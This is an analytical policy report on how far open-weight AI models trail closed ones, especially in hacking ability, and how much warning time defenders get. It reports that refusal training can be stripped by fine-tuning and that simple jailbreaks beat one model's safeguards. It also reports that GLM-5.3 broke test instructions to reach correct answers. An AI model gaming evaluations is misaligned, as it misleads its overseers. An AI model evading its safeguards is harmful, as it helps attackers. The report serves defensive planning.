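# Safety strategy when open-weight AI models reach the frontier without warning time

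## What the gap between closed and open models is, and why safety plans rely on it

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training, which produces the weights, costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, so outsiders can use it only through a service, where the developer can monitor their use and withdraw their access.

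The most capable AI models, known as the frontier, have usually been closed, and open-weight models have matched them after a delay, called the lag. For late 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 93 days in general capability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Many plans for managing the risks of AI depend on this lag. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders learn of it some months before anyone can download a model that has it, and they can use that time to prepare.

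### Degrees of openness

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models, from no access outside the company to fully public release. At the closed end, users may have no access, a chat window, a programming interface through which their own software can send requests, or an interface that also lets them fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own examples). The open end starts with downloadable weights. Some developers also release the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

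Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data or code. The weights matter most for safety because anyone who has them can run and change the model.

Bengio and colleagues also describe the large benefits of open release. Researchers and companies that can't afford to train a leading model can study one and build on it, and more people can look for flaws. Speakers of minority languages can adapt the model, and a hospital or law firm can run it on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone.

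### What a developer can do after release

A company that runs a closed model sees the requests users send. It can vet customers before giving them access to more sensitive functions, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people it catches in criminal activity, which Bengio and colleagues say happens often. If someone finds a way past the safeguards, the company can install a fix for every user at once. It can also switch the model off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told reporters that the company permanently deactivated a "rogue model", according to a reporter's notes that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*.

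Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, despite real progress in making the models more robust. But the developer of a closed model can respond to a failure, an option that developers of open-weight models mostly lack.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that there is "no undo button" once a model's weights are public. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but people who already have copies can post them elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer also can't see what people do with a model that runs on their own hardware. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that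 Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite explicit prohibitions in the licence.

The safeguards themselves fare badly too. Some of them, like the filters on requests and answers, are separate software on the developer's servers, and a person who downloads the weights simply does not get them. Others consist of training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and a user with the weights can undo that training cheaply by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting a model to some innocent purpose. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a long-standing commitment to open weights, acknowledged the problem in a risk policy that it posted on December 3, 2026. As 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company wrote that its control over downstream use weakens after publication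 and that its server-side guardrails do not travel with the weights. (By the next day the document had gone from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).)

The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights becomes a serious problem only when the model can do something dangerous, so safety plans need a way to tell when a model has reached that point.

### The sequence that safety plans assume

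A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. A typical example is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. An evaluation trigger is a rule that a particular safety measure starts if a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues call such promises "if-then commitments", and several developers include them in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and there is no established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before it releases a model.

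The tests come in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get something harmful out of the model. Uplift trials measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, because testers who make little effort will miss abilities that a determined user later finds.

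A trigger can be met without proof of danger. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Suppose the ability is breaking into the control systems of a power grid. In the usual plan, a closed developer is the first to build a model that can do this, because it has the most computing power and money. Its testers, or those of a government institute, find the ability before the model goes on sale. The company adds safeguards to its service, restricts who may use the model for security work, and warns the people who run power grids. They spend the following months repairing software, training staff and rehearsing how to restart the system after an attack. They may also be able to use the closed model while attackers cannot. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced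 AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that frontier systems could find and fix flaws faster than more widely available ones could exploit them. Eventually an open-weight model with the same ability appears and somebody strips out its safeguards, but by then power grids are no longer easy targets.

The open-weight model in this scenario becomes possible because the price of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Frontier models keep getting more expensive, which can hide this trend from anyone who watches only the newest ones. A grid operator has to worry about the fixed level of ability needed to attack a grid, which more and more people can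 afford.

Warning time is the part of the lag left for preparation after someone notices the ability and the people responsible decide what to do. The lag itself starts when a closed model first has the ability, whether or not anyone has noticed. If the lag is 93 days, and testers take three weeks to recognise the ability and officials take another six weeks to settle on a response, 30 days are left. (The three weeks and the six are invented for the example.) A lag that looks comfortable on a chart of benchmark scores can therefore leave defenders very little time to prepare.

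### The adaptation buffer and societal resilience

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, when society knows what malicious people will soon be able to do and can prepare. She introduced the idea as an alternative to trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce indefinitely, which she thinks would fail.

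Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, and she considers the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for a time a valuable delay. The other is to recognise sooner that a capability is coming, since a clear forecast can start the buffer before any model has fully demonstrated the capability. For example, OpenAI had stated that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun and that work on defences should begin too.

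Bernardi and colleagues consider what defenders might do with the time. They trace harm from AI along a chain of five links: somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety work on advanced systems acts on the first two links, by changing what developers build or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues find that once a capability exists and has spread, society can still intervene in three places, by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. They apply this to spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person, here an employee with access to company secrets) and to terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

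| Intervention | What it does | Against spear phishing | Against attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Makes the harmful use harder or more costly for the attacker | Keep staff names and contact details out of easy reach | Detect intruders early; cooperate across borders to trace and prosecute them |
| Defend | Lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds | Train staff, flag suspect messages, let very few people open sensitive files | Find and patch flaws with AI tools; share information about attacks |
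| Remedy | Limits the damage after an attempt succeeds | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust the haul | Give hospitals backup power, rehearse restarting the grid, compensate victims |

Bernardi and colleagues point out a similar division of labour in climate policy, where cutting emissions reduces warming and sea walls reduce the harm from the warming that still happens.

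Societal resilience is the capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI that is already available. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as society's ability to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Bengio and colleagues divide it into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping backups offline. They report that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-enabled harm in particular.

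Speed is a problem for any plan that begins when the trigger fires. A company can turn on a filter in an afternoon, but changing how thousands of hospitals or water utilities run their computers takes far longer. Bernardi and colleagues note that the measures that reduced the harm from smoking came decades after that harm was widely understood.

### How the warning can vanish

Open developers may catch up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the performance of the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some of the catching up comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes much less computing than training from scratch. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, holds that large-scale distillation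 can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A leak would be quicker still. The weights of Meta's first Llama model were online a week after the company began giving them to researchers on request. Toner raises the possibility that, without any new release, someone finds a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. People would already have downloaded the weights by the time anyone had reason to worry about them.

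The gap can also narrow if closed developers slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement so that risk prevention could keep up. His company, Anthropic, has since delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经, 2026) puts that delay at six weeks or more and reports OpenAI's disclosure that it paused the training and evaluation of its strongest model in September 2026. If every closed developer lost six weeks and open developers kept their pace, a lag of 93 days would shrink to 51. It would shrink by less if open developers relied on distillation, because they would also have to wait for the stronger models. A slowdown gives defenders more time before anyone has the dangerous ability, but it shortens the period in which they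 can see from a closed model what is coming.

The operators of power grids and hospitals can also lose their warning time if a closed developer finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and tells nobody, or tells only a government. The lag between closed and open models is then as long as ever, but the operators don't know they need to prepare.

An open-weight model may also be the first to reach a capability, because a developer that trails overall can lead in one area. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, Kimi K3 was reportedly the first open model to pull ahead of proprietary rivals on a major coding benchmark. Coding skill is not in itself a dangerous capability, and a coding benchmark doesn't test for one. But if an open model pulled ahead in the ability to attack software or design a pathogen, there would have been no warning from closed models, and tests might not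 reveal the ability until after the weights were public.

### Four responses

Governments and developers who cannot count on a warning have four broad responses. They can build societal resilience through standing defences, which are protections funded and built before any test shows the need. They can limit open release by law or through release gates, which are conditions a model must meet before its developer publishes the weights. They can control training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for instance by restricting who may buy the most advanced chips. Or they can accept that some models will cross a threshold without any test or institution noticing, and plan for that. Özcan and colleagues warn that the danger may then come to light only after people have misused the model.

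## Measuring how far open models trail in each area of risk

To measure the lag in one area of risk, such as hacking, an analyst runs a new open-weight model on a set of tests for that area. The analyst then finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests and counts the time between the two releases.

The length of the lag depends on which dates are used. On an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so Raschka puts the lag at release at 64 days. His figure of 93 days counts to December 3 instead, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model through its own service since October 23, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi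 K3.1 Pro* (2026), and counting to that date gives 52 days.

The 64-day figure matters most to defenders, because the developer can still monitor users and cut them off until the weights are released. The 93-day figure is the age of the best downloadable capability on a given day.

All three figures measure the lag only for closed models that open ones have already matched. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the same index, and nobody will know how long open developers need to match it until one of them does. If open developers are slowing down, the figures won't reflect it for a while.

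### Estimates for general capability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and 8 points.

A difference of one month is too small to show a trend, given the error in the scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has a score of 151.6 in the data behind the May estimate, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week, scored 158.2, inside that interval. (Some of the error is probably common to all the models, so the order of the two is safer than the interval suggests.)

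Raschka's lags at release vary much more from model to model. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on December 1, 2026. On this measure, Meta's Llama was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026, so the series is weak evidence that the lag is shrinking steadily towards zero.

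A general index also averages over abilities unrelated to any particular danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, includes a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on this test.

### The British study of hacking ability

The most complete estimate for a single area of risk is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and compared them with earlier closed models.

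One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. A model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

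At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February. That is a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built into them. In the range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, about where Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2, had stopped. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

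AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of test, tasks and ranges. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep track of a long job. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking has since narrowed.

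The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

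AISI gave every model the same number of attempts and tokens. But an attacker's budget is in dollars, and one Opus run on the range costs as much as about 70 runs of V4-Pro. A comparison at equal cost might well show a shorter lag, at least where failed attempts do the attacker no harm. In a real network, failed attempts would often harm the attacker by setting off alarms. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering an alert.

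AISI states other limits too. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Its results cover only hacking, and they don't show whether open developers will reproduce the big jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### How the American institute puts models on one scale

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind in hacking, the same gap as in AISI's narrow tasks, and six months behind overall.

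CAISI gets these figures with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then plots each model's ability against its release date. On the scale of its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it would solve it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). Models given different tests can appear on the same chart if the tests overlap enough.

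The method gives each model only one ability, θ, so it has to assume that the model with the higher θ is more likely to succeed on every task. About five weeks after the date on CAISI's assessment, Z.ai announced a successor to GLM-5.2 that fit this assumption poorly.

### GLM-5.3: level with the frontier or months behind it

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights on August 25, after a short delay for safety testing. The company's own tests, as given in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, include two hacking benchmarks:

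| Model | Type | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | | 24.4% |

On CyberGym no closed model then listed had matched GLM-5.3, so the lag was zero or less. On ExploitBench it was still well behind. CAISI had earlier measured Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2% on that benchmark, so a closed model had reached GLM-5.3's level by April, between four and five months before the weights came out. (The test set-ups differ somewhat, so this is rough.)

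Even that figure depends on whether models with restricted access count. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview because Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests, the public models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about 40% or less. The next candidate is Claude Fable 5, which was available from June 9 and did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Raschka's rule, the lag was about eleven weeks. Barry used Epoch AI's index of several hacking benchmarks and got the six to seven months already mentioned.

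The two benchmarks measure different parts of an attack. In CyberGym, a model looks for a known flaw in source code and confirms it by triggering an error. In ExploitBench, the model starts with one of 41 identified flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns points in stages, first for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then for reading and writing memory at will, and finally for running any code the attacker likes, which is the most serious result.

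Someone repairing software mostly needs the skill that CyberGym measures. An attacker also needs to exploit the flaw, so ExploitBench is a better guide to the danger, and the 54.4% on ExploitBench should worry a defender more than the 84.5% on CyberGym. CyberGym may also now be too easy to separate the leading models. Its top three scores are within one percentage point of each other, and when scores approach a benchmark's maximum, the measured lag tends to disappear however large the real lag is. The same thing happens on CAISI's mathematics tests. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and the much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0%.

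The same split had appeared with GLM-5.2. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found the model on a par with leading American ones at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. A month later, the two government institutes, which also tested exploitation, put it at least four months behind.

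Z.ai tested its own model, so its scores call for the usual caution. noze's review of the release, *GLM-5.3*, found in the footnotes that Z.ai had adjusted the time limit on a third benchmark, ExploitGym, to each model's speed instead of using real time. There is also evidence that GLM-5.3 sometimes cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular got successful multistage attacks out of the model but found in a separate evaluation that it broke instructions to reach correct answers. A score that includes such answers overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. The model may still be dangerous, since attackers have no reason to care which method it uses to break in.

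### Outside tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. They found it clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The final stage of the test is running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 reached that stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

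In "The Last Ones" Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Two closed models had finished in six and seven runs out of ten. An average of 17 steps sounds a long way from success, and yet someone with the patience to try ten times would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one complete attack, if one in ten is the true rate. (One success in ten runs is thin evidence for any rate.)

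The institutes call these results preliminary. Kimi K3's position on their overall hacking scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. Still, the company Irregular got similar results in its own tests, reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 sustained long attacks in a set of challenges that GLM-5.2 had failed to solve any of, but it produced no verified solution in the harder set, FrontierCyber.

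Two months later Anthropic tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on software without human help. They write that the models Anthropic had been expecting since April "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tried. They add that defenders can use the same abilities.

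Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, particularly in the comparison of safeguards. But the institutes had seen similar results when testing the safeguards of other open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the institutes' tests, and GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Fasano and colleagues also cite a September 17 CAISI assessment that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

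All of these testers agree that each new open-weight model in the summer of 2026 was better at hacking than the last, and that users met little resistance from the models. Their findings on writing a complete exploit differ, but they tested different models. In July, Kimi K3 could not run code of the attacker's choice through any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, but that result did not show that the open-weight models available at the end of August would also fail.

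### What distorts the count

Weak elicitation usually makes the lag look too long, because a tester may know the closed models better or run an open-weight model on badly configured machines. In CAISI's mathematics tests, Z.ai's model scored 5 to 10% lower without an instruction that Z.ai recommends. CAISI had first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out faults in its own installation. Many testers can't use a Chinese developer's own service for fear of exposing their private questions, and the outside hosts they use instead sometimes run the model slightly wrong.

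Safeguards can have a similar effect. CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters off, to see the most they could do, but left the refusal training in every model. Criminals with the weights can remove that training, so a test of the published version may understate what the model will do for them.

Test questions that leak into a model's training data make the model appear closer to the frontier than it is. Developers can get a milder version of the same effect by training on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 measurements, open-weight models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months where they were private. Each measurement is the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open-weight model did.

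In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private benchmark than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and keeps private, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Leaked SWE-Bench questions may explain the difference between the two benchmarks, but PortBench could also be harder and so spread the models out more.

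Private tests don't always favour closed models. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private set of ten break-in scenarios built from flaws the testers found themselves. One of these flaws let them take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.2, did better on the set than Opus 4.6, a closed model only two months older.

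Unreleased closed models make the true lag longer than the measured one. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer had an ability for three months before selling it, a measured lag of 64 days is a true lag of about five months. Those three months count as warning only if the company tells someone, as Anthropic did when it announced what Mythos Preview could do while restricting who could use it. An analyst measuring warning should count from that announcement, even though a table of public models would leave it out.

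Sudden jumps make any average a poor forecast. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as much on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, whose weights had come out ten weeks earlier. Z.ai gave the old model more post-training rather than training a new one from scratch. The practice tasks were more numerous and varied, and some rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not been aiming for such a large gain in exploiting those flaws. AISI's July range of four to seven months would still have been fairly useful to a defender here. Counted from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, it runs from August to November. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score in August, so a defender who had planned for the middle of the range would have been late.

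How far open models trail overall can't stand in for how far they trail in a dangerous area, where the gap may be larger or smaller. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both score 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, three points below Claude Opus 5, yet on ExploitBench one scored 32.2% and the other 54.4%. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, whereas in the estimates from late 2026, open-weight models are about two to three months behind overall and six to seven months behind in hacking.

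None of these estimates includes a comparable figure for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI did not score the answers for accuracy, so the test measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge of biology. To estimate a lag, testers would have to grade the accuracy of open and closed models on the same dangerous questions, and keep the questions private.

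## Working out whether the warning is long enough

Whether a lag is long enough depends on how long the defence takes to set up. A four-month lag is plenty for a defence that takes three weeks, but far too short for one that takes a year.

### The time budget

Let L be the lag. The detection time, D, runs from the day a closed model first has a dangerous ability to the day the people responsible know about it. The decision time, C, is how long those people take to choose a response and order it, and the deployment time, P, is how long it then takes to put the response in place. A defence that starts with an evaluation trigger is ready D + C + P after the ability first appears. An open-weight model with the same ability arrives after L, so the defence is late by

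D + C + P − L.

A negative result means that the defence is ready early.

Suppose that detection takes one month, decision two and deployment three. (These numbers are illustrative.) The defence then needs six months in all:

| Lag | Warning time left for deployment | Defence late by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 3 weeks | none | about 5.3 months |
| Zero | none | 6 months |

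With a lag of five months, officials could be on time by deciding in one month instead of two. With a lag of three weeks, they would be more than two months late even if they noticed and decided instantly, because deployment alone takes three months.

The steps can overlap. If a water company drafts its plans while officials are still deciding, the total is shorter than the sum.

Since L is a forecast, it is safer to work out the budget for a range of values. AISI's range for hacking was four to seven months. At four months the defence in this example is two months late, and at seven it is a month early. Using the midpoint gives a delay of only two weeks, which is misleading because being early in one case would not shorten the two months of exposure in the other.

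### Defences that spread gradually

The formula suits a defence that gives no protection until it is complete, but many defences protect one hospital or company at a time. Suppose, again for illustration, that the unprotected share halves every month once deployment begins. If deployment begins three months before the open-weight model arrives, 12.5% will still be unprotected on arrival, compared with 100% if it begins only then.

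The share keeps falling after the model arrives, so the total exposure from then on is the area under a shrinking curve. After m months of preparation it comes to

2^(−m) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × 2^(−m)

months of full exposure. For 1,000 hospitals, that is about 1,440 hospital-months with no preparation and 180 with three months of it. Each extra month of preparation halves the total.

If the open-weight model arrives while officials are still detecting and deciding, every hospital stays exposed until deployment begins. The next table keeps the one month for detection and the two for decision:

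| Lag | Hospitals exposed when the model arrives | Total exposure from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% | 180 hospital-months |
| 5 months | 25% | 360 hospital-months |
| 3 months | 100% | 1,440 hospital-months |
| 3 weeks | 100% | 3,750 hospital-months |
| Zero | 100% | 4,440 hospital-months |

With a five-month lag, the first defence was a month late, but this one still protects three-quarters of the hospitals in time. A defence of this kind is therefore worth starting even when it cannot be finished in time. Most of the proportional increase in exposure also comes well before the lag reaches zero. Shortening the lag from six months to three multiplies total exposure by eight, while shortening it from three weeks to nothing adds less than a fifth.

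Steady halving is an optimistic assumption, because the hospitals that can install the defence most easily usually do so first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, notes that many computer systems go without security updates for months or years. If a tenth of the 1,000 hospitals never installed the defence, they would add 100 hospital-months of exposure every month, however long the warning had been. Attackers also look for unprotected hospitals, so the last 12.5% may suffer far more than 12.5% of the attacks.

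### How long official tests take

The illustrative figure of one month for detection is close to the times recorded for official tests of open-weight models. Reports give different release dates for GLM-5.2, but June 16, 2026 is well supported. CAISI (2026) uses it, and SemiAnalysis found that the model's weights page on Hugging Face was created that day. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, gives August 14 as the release date for GLM-5.3, with the weights following later. The date of the slowest test in the table, by Japan's AI Safety Institute, comes from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

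| Model | Who tested it | Results published | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | American institute | July 17 | 31 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | British and American institutes | July 23 | 7 days after the hosted service opened, 4 days before the weights were due |
| GLM-5.3 | American institute | September 17 | 34 days after the hosted service opened, 23 after the weights |
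| GLM-5.3 | Japanese institute | October 30 | 77 days after the hosted service opened, 66 after the weights |

The detection time depends on who needs to know. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on July 8, after 22 days, and published it nine days later. (The full report's cover is dated July 8, but its text quotes Z.ai's market value as of July 17.) An official with access to the unpublished findings could have started preparing on day 22, but a hospital's security manager had to wait until day 31. A government that waited for Japan's results on GLM-5.3 would have had its answer six weeks later than one that relied on CAISI's.

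UK AISI and CAISI can assess a model in a week if they accept a partial answer, as they did with Kimi K3. They ran only some of their tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and revised the published assessment on August 12. A rough result after a week is probably more useful to defenders than a thorough one after five weeks, as long as the first steps they take in response are easy to reverse.

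These figures differ slightly from D, because the usual plan starts counting with a closed model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the public detection time was zero if the count starts on April 7, when Anthropic announced the model and its hacking ability together. If an open-weight model is the first to have an ability, the delays in the table become the detection time, and the weights may be public for three to five weeks before an official finding appears. That estimate is optimistic for other dangers, because the testers already had hacking tests ready and knew that these models might do well on them.

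### How long governments take to decide

Mythos Preview also gives a rough measure of how long decisions take in the United States. President Trump declined to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, 44 days after Anthropic's announcement, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The White House had already invited the heads of AI companies, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, day 56. Some of its instructions set further deadlines. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the committee responsible for the government's national security systems 30 days to prioritise the defence of those systems, which takes the count to day 86.

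The first binding instruction to civilian agencies came on June 10, day 64, when CISA (2026), the government's cyber defence agency (separate from CAISI, which tests models), ordered them to fix the most dangerous software flaws sooner. Agencies must fix the worst flaws, which attackers are already exploiting on exposed systems, within three days, but they have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of known flaws and on how quickly attackers use them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

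With real dates, the budget looks like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detection, counted from Anthropic's announcement | 0 days |
| Decision, to CISA's directive | 64 days |
| Deployment, to the agencies' deadline of December 7 | 180 days |
| Lag, to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on August 25 | 140 days |
| Late by | 104 days |

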